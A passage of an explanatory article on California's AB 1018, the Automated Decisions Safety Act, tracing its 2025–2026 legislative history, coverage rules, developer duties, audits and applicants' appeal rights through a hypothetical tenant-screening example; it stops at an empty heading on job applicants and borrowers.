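# California's AB 1018, the Automated Decisions Safety Act (2025–2026)

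## What the bill was, which decisions it covered and how it ended

AB 1018, the Automated Decisions Safety Act, was a bill in the California Legislature's 2025–2026 session. It would have regulated software that scores, ranks or recommends people when employers, landlords, lenders, schools or public agencies make important decisions about them. It would have imposed duties on the companies that build such software and the businesses and agencies that use it, and given some rights to the people affected. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the San Ramon area east of San Francisco, introduced it on February 20, 2025, and the Assembly passed it that June. It then sat inactive in the Senate for most of a year, lost much of its content in August 2026, and died at the end of that month without a vote of the full Senate.

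Software of this kind is much older than chatbots. Résumé rankers and tenant-screening tools take in facts about a person and return a number or a label, which a human may or may not follow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, granted in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that the stakes are often low, but added that such decisions can sometimes affect people's rights or their access to critical services. Her bill was aimed at the high-stakes cases, and much of the fight over it was about how far it reached beyond them.

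*AB 1018*, a September 9, 2025 briefing for senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, gives her case for the bill. She wrote that "well-intentioned but flawed technology is a matter of state concern." She argued that these systems often rest on unrepresentative data, faulty classifications or flawed design, and so can worsen the harms they are supposed to fix, and that people cannot see what part the software played in a decision about them. She wanted developers to test the systems and the people affected to be notified.

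In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that brings the proposal to a legislator. AB 1018's sponsors were SEIU California, the state arm of the Service Employees International Union, and TechEquity Action, an advocacy group. In the same briefing, they cited lending models that were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as White applicants with the same finances, and health care software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

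### From introduction to the last day of the session

The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 9–3 on April 22, 2025, followed by the judiciary committee 8–3 on April 29 and the appropriations committee 10–3 on May 23, according to the action history on FastDemocracy's *Automated decision systems* page. The full Assembly passed it 50–16 on June 2, with 13 members not voting. In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved it 11–2 on July 15, and the Appropriations Committee approved it 5–2 on August 29.

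By then both sides had large coalitions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, reported in *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) that it had joined 48 organizations in a letter of support. Unions made up much of the supporting side, along with Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and a number of civil rights and legal aid groups. The opposition included the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet, banks, insurers, staffing firms and hospitals. It also included public bodies, which is less usual for a consumer bill: Los Angeles County, the University of California, the association of county election officials and the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts.

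Amendments on September 5, 2025 narrowed the bill, but it still did not reach a vote. A week later, in the last hours of that year's session, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan made it a "two-year bill", which the Legislature could take up again in 2026. CalMatters (2025) reported that she wanted more time to talk with Governor Gavin Newsom and the bill's more than 70 opponents. *1018 Legislative Update*, from her office, gave much the same reason and quoted her calling the pause "not a retreat from our responsibility to protect Californians." *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that tech industry concerns had helped to scuttle the measure. On September 13, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at the request of Senator Scott Wiener.

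It stayed there until August 21, 2026, when the Senate took it out and amended it heavily. The Senate amended it again on August 28. On August 30, it ordered the bill to third reading, the stage at which the full chamber votes. The session ended the next day, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The full Senate did not vote on the bill.

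AB 1018 missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. It cannot carry over to another year because 2026 was the second year of a two-year session, as Alajaji (2026) notes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*. CalMatters' *AB 1018* page still lists the bill as "In Progress", and GovBuddy's *AB 1018* page, last verified on September 1, 2026, lists its passage as "Not yet", but neither page has an entry after August 30. The Senate never held a roll-call vote on the bill, so it is unclear from the record whether it lacked votes or ran out of time.

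Lawmakers did regulate this kind of software in the same year, passing the No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, which Newsom signed. It bars employers from firing or disciplining someone on an AI system's determination alone, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a news report on the website of the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. SB 947 covers a few kinds of decision in one field, so it is narrower than AB 1018, which would have covered many fields.

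### The test for coverage

The bill involved three parties. The *developer* designs, codes, substantially modifies or otherwise produces the system. The *deployer* is the business or public agency that uses it to make or help make a decision, and the *subject* is the person the decision is about. A company that builds and uses its own hiring software is both developer and deployer. Whether a party had duties or rights under the bill depended on four questions, and the answers changed between the text of September 5, 2025 (the September 2025 version) and the final text of August 28, 2026 (the August 2026 version).

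Both versions of the bill define an *automated decision system*, or ADS, as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. Its purpose or use must be to "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking", and it must materially affect people. Because the definition covers systems that only assist, a hiring manager who glances at a ranking and then makes up her own mind is still using an ADS. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, identity verification tools, calculators, databases and spreadsheets.

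The bill applied only to *consequential decisions*, meaning decisions in a listed field. The September 2025 version listed 16 fields. The amendments of August 21, 2026 struck nine, and the final version a week later kept the remaining seven.

| Field | September 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Covered | Covered |
| Education and vocational training | Nine uses | Six uses; cheating detection, evaluation and proctoring dropped |
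| Housing and lodging | Covered | Covered |
| Health care and health insurance | Covered | Covered, with a broad exemption |
| Financial services | Covered | Covered |
| Government | Benefits, services and penalties | Benefits and services |
| Insurance | Covered | Covered |
| Essential utilities, including transportation | Covered | Dropped |
| Family planning, adoption, reproductive services, child protection assessments | Covered | Dropped |
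| Criminal justice (pretrial release, sentencing, alternatives to incarceration) | Covered | Dropped |
| Legal services | Covered | Dropped |
| Private arbitration | Covered | Dropped |
| Mediation | Covered | Dropped |
| Elections | Covered | Dropped |
| Places of public accommodation | Covered | Dropped |
| Internet and telecommunications access | Covered | Dropped |

Some of the remaining fields are broad. "Employment" covers hiring, firing, pay, hours, schedules, task assignments, productivity requirements and workplace safety. Housing includes rentals, home appraisals, rental subsidies and publicly supported housing.

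The August 28 amendments also reworded the general definition of a consequential decision, which had been one that "materially impacts the cost, terms, quality, or accessibility" of something on the list. The new definition covers a decision, determination or action about a person that relates to the provision of a listed thing, or to the person's access to it, eligibility for it, selection for it or compensation for it. It is hard to say whether this is narrower, because it ties the decision to an individual but drops the word "materially", which had kept trivial decisions out. The definition of an ADS still required that the software itself materially affect people.

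A system could meet both of those tests and still not be covered, because from September 5, 2025 the bill applied only to software that *profiles* someone. Profiling means taking in the subject's personal information and issuing a simplified output to evaluate that person or predict outcomes specific to them. The previous version, dated July 17, 2025, required only that the system serve to make or facilitate a consequential decision. A program that forecasts rents for a whole neighborhood may well change what a tenant pays, but it doesn't evaluate any particular person, so the profiling test would seem to exclude it.

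The same amendments carved out generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. In the August 2026 wording, a generative system is not covered if it is "not intended or advertised" for profiling people in order to make or facilitate consequential decisions. It is unclear how this applies when an employer pastes résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five. The output is a recommendation about named people, and the general definition covers systems "used by" a deployer to profile. But if the chatbot's maker neither intends nor advertises it for hiring, the carve-out seems to override that definition. The drafters did not specify whose intention counts, and an employer could intend to use the chatbot for profiling even if its maker did not.

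The bill's exemptions grew with each round of amendments. The September 2025 version exempted systems whose sole purpose was cybersecurity, flying aircraft, national security work for federal agencies, catching fraudulent electronic payments, advertising, or physical security. A deployer's use of an ordinary consumer credit score did not by itself trigger any duty. On August 21, 2026, the Senate also exempted most of the work of health providers and insurers under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. The August 28 amendments widened the payments exemption to cover fraud and identity theft in general. They also exempted clinical laboratory testing, drug and device manufacturing, and tools for money-laundering and sanctions checks, if those tools do not assess credit risk.

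The bill also partly exempted companies covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, by excusing them from the developer's duties for systems meant for decisions about financial services. But the drafters didn't update the exemption's cross-reference. The final text still cites paragraph (7) of subdivision (c), where financial services appeared in 2025, although the August renumbering moved them to paragraph (5) of subdivision (d). The bill was rewritten twice in the last ten days of the session, which may explain the error. A court would probably have worked out what the Legislature meant.

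### The objections, and which of them the amendments answered

Opponents complained from the start about breadth and cost, and they tied the two together. In a letter of June 24, 2025, CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, labeled the bill a "cost driver" that reached businesses of every size and swept in low-risk tools already in use. Public agencies put figures on the same worry. The Senate Appropriations Committee collected their estimates, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted them:

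| Who would bear the cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Local agencies, statewide | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year |
| State agencies that use such systems, combined | Possibly hundreds of millions a year |
| Judicial Council | Likely hundreds of millions a year |
| UC Health | $42 million once, about $24 million ongoing |
| Health and Human Services, 12 departments | Low millions to low tens of millions a year |
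| State Water Board | Likely millions a year |
| State Controller | About $1.4 million a year for two years, then $761,000 |
| Civil Rights Department (enforcement) | About $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| Department of Justice (enforcement) | $2.5 million or less |

There is some reason to doubt these numbers. They predate the amendments of September 5, 2025, and the total for state agencies still counts an opt-out right that the July 17 version had already removed. Several of the bodies that supplied them were also lobbying against the bill. The agencies also disagreed about what counted as an ADS. The Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation reported that it used none, but then listed several risk assessment tools it does use, including COMPAS, and warned of a significant cost if the bill applied to them. The Controller's figure was for systems it might adopt later. The estimates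 are fairly good evidence that the bodies that supplied them could not tell from the definitions how many of their systems the bill would cover.

The State Water Board gave the most concrete example. It called the definition vague and said it could cover "excel workbooks", which its staff use widely and which inform decisions that might count as consequential. To address this, the September 5 amendments added "spreadsheet" to the list of things that are not an ADS. Read literally, that exclusion is broad enough to exempt a landlord who builds a scoring formula in Excel, although the same formula in a purchased web application would be covered.

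The courts had a more serious objection, which was that they could lose all their pretrial risk tools. Judges in California use these tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend if released. Universities, nonprofits and the state of Virginia developed some of them, and the Judicial Council of California argued that such developers had little financial reason to meet California's requirements. In its *Senate Floor Alert*, the Council still opposed the bill after the September 2025 amendments unless the Legislature amended it further. The August 2026 version resolved the objection by dropping criminal justice altogether, including sentencing and probation, which Bauer-Kahan had named among the decisions that needed guardrails.

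UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, attributed its cost figures of $42 million and $24 million to audits, administrative processes, staff training and software changes. After the HIPAA exemption of August 21, 2026, a hospital would have kept the full set of duties only for decisions about employment and about patients' eligibility for financial help. For other decisions, it would only have had to notify the patient beforehand. The sponsors had argued for the bill by citing software that underestimates how much care Black patients need, but decisions made with that software would mostly have required only this notice.

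The August 21 amendments also removed developer testing and outside audits, which had been a large part of the expected cost. Business groups acknowledged the change but still opposed the bill. The Orange County Business Council (OCBC), in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), called the amendments "meaningful improvements". It still objected to adding another set of state-specific rules to existing privacy, employment and consumer law, and to a patchwork of rules across the states.

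In its August alert to senators, CalChamber (2026) mainly demanded that the bill cover only tools that replace human judgment in high-stakes decisions, not those that assist it. It also wanted the bill to drop the notices and the correction and appeal rights, leave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, allow 60 days to fix a violation, bar local rules, and give smaller businesses relief. CalChamber seems to have been responding to the August 21 text, because the August 28 version included the enforcement terms it asked for, with exceptions to the 60 days, and applied the correction and appeal requirements only to deployers with more than 25 employees. The bill kept the notices and the word "assist", and its final text does not bar local rules.

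"Assist" was probably the hardest of these to give up. If the bill had covered only software that decides alone, a deployer could have avoided its requirements by having an employee click "approve" on each recommendation. But keeping the word also meant the bill covered many ordinary business tools.

A coalition of financial groups told the Senate in 2025 that a right to appeal would require mortgage lenders to use manual underwriting, which the industry has not regularly used for almost three decades. The 2026 amendments let creditors rely on the notices they already send under federal law, provided those notices contained the information the bill required, but did not exempt creditors from appeals.

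### An example: a tenant-screening score

As an example, suppose a software vendor sells a tenant-screening score to a landlord that has 60 employees and receives 2,500 rental applications a year. The software takes each applicant's income, rental history, court records and credit score, and returns a number from 0 to 100 with a recommendation to accept or decline. A leasing agent looks at the number and decides whether to accept the applicant.

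The vendor is the developer, the landlord is the deployer, and each applicant is a subject. The software is an ADS because it issues a score that assists a human decision. Rental housing is on the list of covered decisions in both versions, and the score profiles an individual from personal information. None of the exemptions applies. Looking only at an ordinary consumer credit score would create no duty, but here the credit score is one input to a different product.

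The landlord has 60 employees, which is above the 25-employee threshold for correction and appeal in the August 2026 version. At 2,500 applicants a year, and assuming few people apply twice, the score affects about 7,500 people in three years, which is above the threshold of 6,000 in both versions. A deployer above that threshold takes on the developer's duties if it uses the system in a way the developer has not approved, receives no documentation from the developer, or substantially modifies the system.

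## What developers would have had to test, audit and hand over

In the tenant-screening example, the vendor would have had to do most of the work under the September 2025 version. Every year it would have had to write an *impact assessment* describing what the score is for, how accurate it is and whether it affects some groups differently from others. From 2030 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor.

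The bill called the developer's document a "performance evaluation" until September 5, 2025, when the Senate renamed it an "impact assessment". Versions before July 17, 2025 had used "impact assessment" for an outside auditor's review of a system already in use (the deployer audit). The Senate deleted that review in July.

### The yearly assessment

A developer with a system on the market before January 1, 2026 would have had until the end of 2026 to finish its first assessment. A system released on or after that date would have needed one before release. Developers would then have had to repeat the assessment every year.

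Under the bill text on CalMatters' page, the developer must describe the system's purpose and list its *developer-approved uses*, the contexts in which it intends the system to make or facilitate a decision. For each use, the developer must document the accuracy and reliability it expects and state whether it intends any disparate treatment, meaning that the system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. If so, the developer must give the conditions for that treatment and record whether the treatment is necessary for that use and whether it considered alternatives. It must answer the same questions about any disparate impact (a differential effect on a group that shares a protected characteristic) that is "reasonably likely to occur".

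The bill takes its 14 protected characteristics from the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's main law against discrimination by businesses. They include race, sex, disability, primary language and immigration status, but not age, so a developer whose hiring software marked down older applicants would not have had to record that.

The bill was less clear about how much testing developers had to do. The July 17 version required developers to "evaluate the expected performance" of the system and document the results. The September 5 amendments dropped the requirement to evaluate and kept only the requirement to document. They also cut the entries on the effects of fine-tuning (adjusting the model with more data), the developer's steps against unanticipated disparate impacts, and any such impacts that customers had reported. A week later, the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan still described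 the bill as requiring that systems "be tested for any embedded biases." A developer could hardly state an expected accuracy without some testing, but the bill had no rules on what data to use, how recent it had to be or how to measure accuracy.

Earlier versions also required a new evaluation after any substantial modification. The July amendments removed that requirement because Bauer-Kahan had agreed to limit evaluations to one a year. A vendor could apparently have changed its model in February and waited until the following January to reassess it.

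### What the vendor would have written down

Suppose the vendor runs its score on 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from each of two ethnic groups. The software recommends accepting 600 people from the first group (60%) and 420 from the second (42%). The assessment might then look like this, with every figure invented:

| Required entry | The vendor's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To estimate whether an applicant will pay rent on time |
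| Approved uses | Screening applicants for rental housing |
| Expected accuracy and reliability | Correct for 81% of past tenants; the same application always gets the same score |
| Intended disparate treatment | None; ethnicity is not an input |
| Likely disparate impact | Yes; 60% of one group accepted, 42% of the other |
| Conditions | Mostly where court records show an eviction filing |
| Necessary for this use? | Yes; filings help to predict missed rent |
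| Alternatives considered? | Yes; ignoring dismissed filings raises 42% to 52% and lowers accuracy to 80% |

A less careful vendor could have written much less. The bill doesn't define "necessary", so the vendor decides for itself what qualifies. It only has to record whether it considered alternatives, and it can simply answer "no". Read strictly, the bill may not count the alternative in the table, because it leaves an eight-point gap and the bill refers to alternatives "not involving disparate impacts". The vendor also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, which a rental application may not show.

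Once the vendor had documented all this, it could sell the score, because the bill set no pass mark. Selection rates of 60% and 59% would count as a differential effect, as would 60% and 42%, and neither gap would have stopped the sale. By comparison, federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A rate of 42% is only 70% of 60%, so it falls below that threshold.

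But documenting the gap would not have made it lawful, because the bill expressly did not authorize any disparate impact or disparate treatment that another law prohibits. In its April 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it did not want businesses to write "what amounts to a legal opinion" about unlawful discrimination. The bill therefore required them to report facts and left the question of legality to existing statutes. A company that kept using the score despite a substantial and unjustified gap could be sued under those statutes, with its own assessment as evidence. The Unruh Act covers only intentional discrimination, but the committee noted that courts may treat a disparate impact as a sign of intent.

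The committee expected this paper trail to give companies a strong incentive not to release discriminatory software. It might also have discouraged them from testing thoroughly, since the results could be used as evidence against them. After September 5, the bill set no explicit minimum for how much testing they had to do.

Business groups objected to the bill's definition of disparate impact. In CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), their coalition letter of June 24, they pointed out that California's jury instructions define disparate impact in employment as a "disproportionate adverse effect" that harms a protected group. The bill, as they said, counted any differential effect, so an assessment could record a "disparate impact" that no court would recognize. The drafters had already limited the definitions to "internal compliance, risk assessment, and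 documentation", which is hard to reconcile with the committee's hope that the documents would be useful in court.

### What the vendor owed its customers

The landlord would not have received the full assessment. The July 17 version entitled deployers to "the results", minus any trade secrets, but the September 2025 version entitled them only to a "high-level summary" of the results. It did not specify what the summary had to contain, so the landlord might have learned that the score affects groups differently without seeing the 42% figure.

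The vendor also had to supply:

- instructions for each approved use
- a description of whether and when the customer can fine-tune the system
- an explanation of the customer's own duties under the bill, including when it would take on the developer's
- any technical information the customer needs to comply

A developer had to keep its assessments, its documents for customers, its correspondence with auditors and a record of any redactions for as long as it offered the system, plus five years. Earlier versions required ten, which CalChamber's coalition said conflicted with state privacy rules against keeping personal data longer than necessary. The developer also had to name at least one employee to oversee compliance and promptly review credible complaints.

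The bill would have made it unlawful to advertise to consumers in California that a system performs in a way its latest assessment does not substantiate. For example, a vendor whose assessment found 81% accuracy could not have advertised 95%. But the rule covered advertising "to consumers", and a vendor of tenant-screening software mostly advertises to landlords. It is unclear whether a sales pitch to a business would have counted.

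### The outside audit

From January 1, 2030, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to check that it had followed the assessment rules. The Assembly committee called this a "regulatory compliance audit". The auditor would have checked whether the developer had listed its approved uses, documented its accuracy and recorded the gap between the groups. Supporters of the bill wrote in EPIC's *[Support] AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) that it ensured an independent third party would verify the developer's tests. That is a generous reading, because nothing in the bill required the auditor to run the score on new applicants.

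The audit timetable was badly drafted. A developer would have had to complete an audit no more than six months after its latest assessment, "and two years after completion of the initial audit". This probably means one audit soon after an assessment and another every two years, but the text doesn't provide for a third audit. A vendor already on the market in 2025 would have written about four assessments before an auditor had to review any of them.

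The vendor would have had to give the auditor any information reasonably necessary for the audit. It could have redacted trade secrets if it told the auditor that it had done so and why. It would then have had to consider the auditor's feedback, try to use it in later versions of the software, and post a high-level summary of the feedback on its website for free. The bill did not require the vendor to publish the assessment itself.

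If an assessment or audit was overdue, the developer could not deploy the system or make it available to "potential deployers" until it finished the work. That could hurt a software company more than a fine. But the ban does not mention existing customers, so a landlord who already had the software might have been able to keep using it.

### The fight over auditors

The bill originally required a second, arguably more useful kind of audit. A deployer whose use of a system affected more than 6,000 people in three years would have needed an outside auditor to review the system before January 1, 2030, and every three years after that. The auditor would have compared the system's observed accuracy with what the developer expected, documented any disparate impacts, noted whether the developer had anticipated them, and checked whether the deployer had kept to the approved uses.

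In the example, the auditor would have looked at the landlord's real applicants, not the vendor's test set. If the audit had found that the second group's acceptance rate was 30% instead of 42%, the vendor would have had to warn its other customers once it received the audit and explain what they could do.

The Assembly committee's analysis gives two examples of tools that performed worse in use than their developers' claims or tests suggested. In 2022, Toronto used software to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe for swimming. The developer claimed 90% accuracy, but beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis prediction tool that had done well in internal tests, but a 2021 study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. An auditor who checked only the developers' paperwork might have found nothing wrong with either tool.

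CalChamber's coalition wanted to drop both audits and let companies assess themselves, as many already did. In its June letter, it argued that very few companies, "potentially only one", could do the audits, so a legal mandate would let them charge inflated fees, which businesses would pass on to consumers. At that point the bill still required developers to have existing systems evaluated and audited by January 1, 2027, which the coalition called logistically impossible. It also complained that the bill set no standards for auditors, who it feared would leak trade secrets.

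The Senate Judiciary Committee argued the opposite in its July 2025 analysis, saying that mandatory audits set a baseline for the whole industry and stop companies from competing by skimping on quality control. It added that audits leave a record of whether a company took reasonable care, which helps courts and regulators when something goes wrong, and that state agencies lack the staff and expertise to do the checking themselves.

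The July 17 amendments delayed developer audits until 2030, so that a market for them could develop, and deleted deployer audits. The committee recorded that Bauer-Kahan agreed to this "despite the benefits of having this layer of oversight."

The delay did not satisfy the opponents. In CalChamber's letter of August 13, 2025, the coalition called the auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and complained that a delay just "kicks" its concerns "down the road". The shortage of auditors was a strong argument against a 2027 deadline but a much weaker one against 2030. Companies enter a market when there are customers, and New York City already required independent bias audits of hiring software.

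The complaint about standards was better founded, because the bill defined neither "auditor" nor "independent". To support its case, the Senate committee cited a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, called independent audits central to accountability. In the same passage, the agency recommended that government help create audit guidelines and certify auditors, but AB 1018 did neither. Bauer-Kahan had a separate bill, AB 1405, to set up an enrollment process for AI auditors.

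The coalition also argued that developers would have to answer for an auditor's mistakes. The September 2025 version addressed this by excluding auditing from the contracted work for which companies were liable, and by letting public lawyers sue auditors directly. But because the deployer audit had been removed, the bill gave auditors almost no duties beyond handing assessments to the Attorney General on request.

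### When the landlord becomes the developer

A deployer could also take on the developer's duties, though not because of its size alone. The landlord in the example is above the threshold of 6,000 people in three years, but it would remain only a deployer if it bought the score, received the vendor's documents and used the score as instructed.

That would have changed if the vendor sent the landlord no documentation during the three years, or if the landlord used the score for something the vendor had not approved, such as setting security deposits. It would also have changed if the landlord substantially modified the system, meaning that the modification materially changed the system's uses or outputs. Fine-tuning would not have counted. A landlord that modified the software and then offered it to other landlords would have become a developer, however few people it screened.

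These rules would have protected the vendor from responsibility for uses it never intended. They would have been harder on the landlord, who would have had to assess software it did not build, in the first case because the vendor had failed to send the documents. The September 2025 version would even have excused developers from giving further technical information to a deployer that had taken on their duties.

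The Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption would have exempted financial companies from most of these duties. Bauer-Kahan agreed to it in July 2025, after a coalition of financial groups asked why the bill did not exempt them altogether. The September amendments also kept financial deployers from taking on the developer's duties. A lending model that a bank built itself would have needed no assessment or audit, but the bank's hiring software would have needed both.

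This gap is strange because the sponsors' first example of harm was biased lending models. Gramm-Leach-Bliley is a privacy law and does not require companies to test for discrimination. Federal fair-lending law would still have applied to the bank, but AB 1018 would not have required it to record any disparities.

### What the August 2026 version left

On August 21, 2026, the Senate removed the assessment and the audit, so no one had to test or audit a system. It also removed the ban on offering overdue systems, the advertising rule and the requirement for a compliance employee. Developers still had to give customers instructions for each approved use, information about fine-tuning and the technical information needed to comply. The August 28 amendments required developers to update these documents after a substantial modification. Developers also had to keep the documents, and records of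 any redactions, for as long as they offered the system plus five years.

GovBuddy's summary still lists impact assessments among the developer's duties, but the August 28 text on the same page does not include them. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2026) no longer contains complaints about audits, and the compliance costs it lists all fall on businesses that use these systems.

The final text kept the 6,000-person rule, but very few developer duties were left for it to pass on. The duty to supply instructions applied only to a developer that "sells, licenses, or otherwise transfers" a system, so a landlord that took on the developer's duties but kept the software to itself would not have had to supply any. The final text still defines "disparate impact" and "disparate treatment", although no duty in it uses either term.

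## What people judged by a system would have been told and could have done

Suppose a landlord's software scores a rental applicant 38 out of 100 because it has matched her to an eviction case against someone with the same name, and the leasing agent turns her down. Her rights under AB 1018 would have been against the landlord, who would have had to notify her before the decision, explain it afterwards, and let her correct wrong information or appeal. She would not have seen the vendor's assessment.

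### The September 2025 version

From January 1, 2027, the landlord would have had to give applicants a plain-language written disclosure before it finalized any decision. Under the September 2025 version on CalMatters' page, the disclosure had to cover:

- the fact that the landlord would use the software, with its name, version number and developer
- whether the developer had approved this use
- the personal characteristics the software measures, the sources of the applicant's information, and any factors known to affect the outcome disproportionately
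- what the output looks like and how the landlord uses it
- whether a person would review the output or the decision
- the applicant's rights to correction and appeal, and the deadlines
- contact details for the landlord and for whoever runs the system or interprets its results

An applicant might never have read the notice. In July 2025, Bauer-Kahan agreed to accept a general notice instead of a personal one, and the September 5 amendments would have let deployers post it on their websites. An automatic reply to the application would also have been enough. CalChamber's coalition had suggested something similar in its June letter, giving the example of a pop-up on a staffing agency's jobs page.

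The explanation after the decision had to reach her directly, within five days. It had to be in English and any other language the landlord regularly used with applicants, and in formats that people with disabilities could use. It repeated much of the earlier notice but applied it to her case. It had to state which of her characteristics the software had measured, which factors had disproportionately affected the result, what role the software had played, and whether a person had used their own judgment or reviewed the output.

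She would probably have learned from this that eviction records counted against her. But the landlord would only have had to describe the "structure and format" of the software's output, so it could have told her that the software produces a number from 0 to 100 without telling her that she got 38. The landlord could also have redacted trade secrets, as long as it told her and explained why. A vendor might well consider the weight its software gives to evictions a trade secret.

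She then had 30 business days to ask for a correction, appeal, or do both. If she sent enough documentation to assess her request, such as court papers showing that the case involved someone else, the landlord had 30 business days to respond. If the landlord found that the correction would change the outcome, it had another 30 days to rectify the decision, "if feasible". If the correction made no difference, it had 30 days to tell her.

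The words "if feasible" matter a lot for housing, because the landlord may have rented the apartment to someone else by then. In that case, the landlord only had to explain why it couldn't rectify the decision and let her ask it to delete her personal information. The bill didn't require the landlord to hold the apartment while it considered her request, or to offer her the next vacancy.

An appeal followed almost the same timetable as a correction, but without the words "if feasible". A landlord that found its original decision incorrect had to rectify it within 30 days, with no exception for an apartment that was no longer available. On a literal reading of the bill, the applicant would have done better to call her complaint an appeal than a request for correction. The bill didn't define "rectify", so a court might have accepted an offer of a similar apartment.

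The bill also didn't define an "incorrect" decision or require a person to review the appeal. The landlord could apparently have run the same software again and sent her the result with an explanation. That would have fixed a mistaken eviction record, but it would have done little for someone who complained that the software weighed accurate data unfairly.

### The right to opt out

Until July 17, 2025, the bill would have required a deployer to give people a reasonable opportunity to opt out of the system's use before it finalized a decision. The deployer could have refused only in a medical emergency, or if it was a financial company making a decision about financial services, and it would have had to explain the refusal. The bill did not specify what would happen after someone opted out. A leasing agent, for example, would presumably have read a rental application without the system's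 score.

The opt-out in AB 1018 had some precedent. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the Biden administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which said people should be able to choose a human alternative "where appropriate". The bill's opt-out was broader, since it applied to nearly every covered decision.

CalChamber's coalition called the opt-out unworkable. It argued that businesses buy these tools to save time and would have to keep a second process running, which small firms might be unable to afford. It gave the example of a factory whose cameras detect workers without helmets and automatically stop the machinery, where letting a worker opt out first could get someone hurt, it said. It also pointed to software built into MRI machines and to estimates of kidney function from blood tests, which often have no good clinical alternative.

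These are good examples, but they mostly support adding exceptions like the one the bill already had for medical emergencies. The cost of a second process is a better argument against the right as a whole. But if 5% of the landlord's 2,500 applicants opted out, its staff would have to review 125 applications a year by hand, or two or three a week. That seems manageable for a company with 60 employees. It would be much harder for another of the coalition's examples, a staffing agency that searches thousands of résumés to fill a nursing shift the next morning.

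The coalition also argued that opt-outs would send people back to human decision-makers, who are also biased, and would give systems that learn from new data a less representative sample. The first point is fair, although an applicant may have good reason to prefer a person if the software has confused her with someone else. The second depends on how many people opt out and who they are, which the coalition did not estimate in its letter.

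Bauer-Kahan agreed to remove the opt-out right completely, and the July 17 amendments did so. Businesses would still have had to follow any opt-out rules that the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted under the state's privacy law. But under AB 1018 itself, a rental applicant could no longer do anything about a landlord's software until the landlord had rejected her.

### The August 2026 version

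The August 21, 2026 amendments limited explanations, corrections and appeals to people who suffered an *adverse outcome*, broadly a denial, a loss or materially worse terms. OCBC called this the most significant change. If the landlord rejected half of its 2,500 applicants a year, it would have had to give 1,250 explanations. The September 2025 version would have required one for every applicant, including those the landlord accepted.

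The rejected applicant would still have qualified, but she would have learned less, and later. The notice before the decision shrank to a "clear and conspicuous" statement that the landlord used or would use the software, with instructions for finding out what kinds of information it assessed and whom to contact. After rejecting her, the landlord would have had 30 days to send a description of the decision and of the software's role in it. She would have had to ask for everything else, and the landlord would then have had 30 business days to answer.

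The August 28 amendments added a 25-employee threshold for correction and appeal, regardless of how many people a company judged. A property manager with 20 employees could have screened 10,000 applicants a year without having to hear any appeals.

The table below shows how long the process could take if the landlord uses all the time it has and, under the August version, the applicant asks for details on the day she gets the notice. In the table, 30 business days equal six weeks because public holidays are left out.

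| Step | September 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord rejects her | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| She learns what role the software played | Day 5 | Day 30 |
| She gets the details | Day 5 | Day 72 |
| Last day to seek a correction or appeal, counting from the rejection | Day 42 | Day 42 |
| Landlord's answer is due, if she files on the last day | Day 84 | Day 84 |
| Landlord must rectify the decision, if it decides on day 84 | Day 114 | Day 114 |

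Under the August 2026 version, the appeal window could close a month before the details arrived. She could have filed without them during the 12 days after the notice. But the landlord had to meet its deadline only if she sent enough documentation to assess her request, which would have been hard to do before she knew what the error was.

She might not have known that she could appeal. The August 28 amendments removed mention of the appeal right from the notice before the decision. They also moved it from the explanation after the decision to the list of details available on request. A landlord could therefore have waited until day 72 to tell her about the right, which would have expired on day 42.

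This depends on how a court would read one badly worded sentence. A deployer that finalizes an adverse decision must give the subject "an opportunity to do both of the following within 30 business days". The drafters didn't specify when the 30 days start:

| When the clock starts | When the window closes | Position when the details arrive on day 72 |
|---|---|---|
| When the landlord rejects her | Day 42 | 30 days too late |
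| When she gets the notice | Day 72 | Last day to file |
| When she gets the details | Day 114 | Six weeks left |

The sentence might also mean that the *landlord* has 30 business days to offer her the opportunity, in which case the bill sets no deadline for her to use it. Counting from the rejection seems the most natural reading, because the decision is the only event the sentence mentions. But a court might well have been reluctant to let a right expire before its holder could learn of it. The September 2025 version had the same wording, but the ambiguity mattered much less there because the applicant would have had the full explanation by day 5.

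### Job applicants and borrowers

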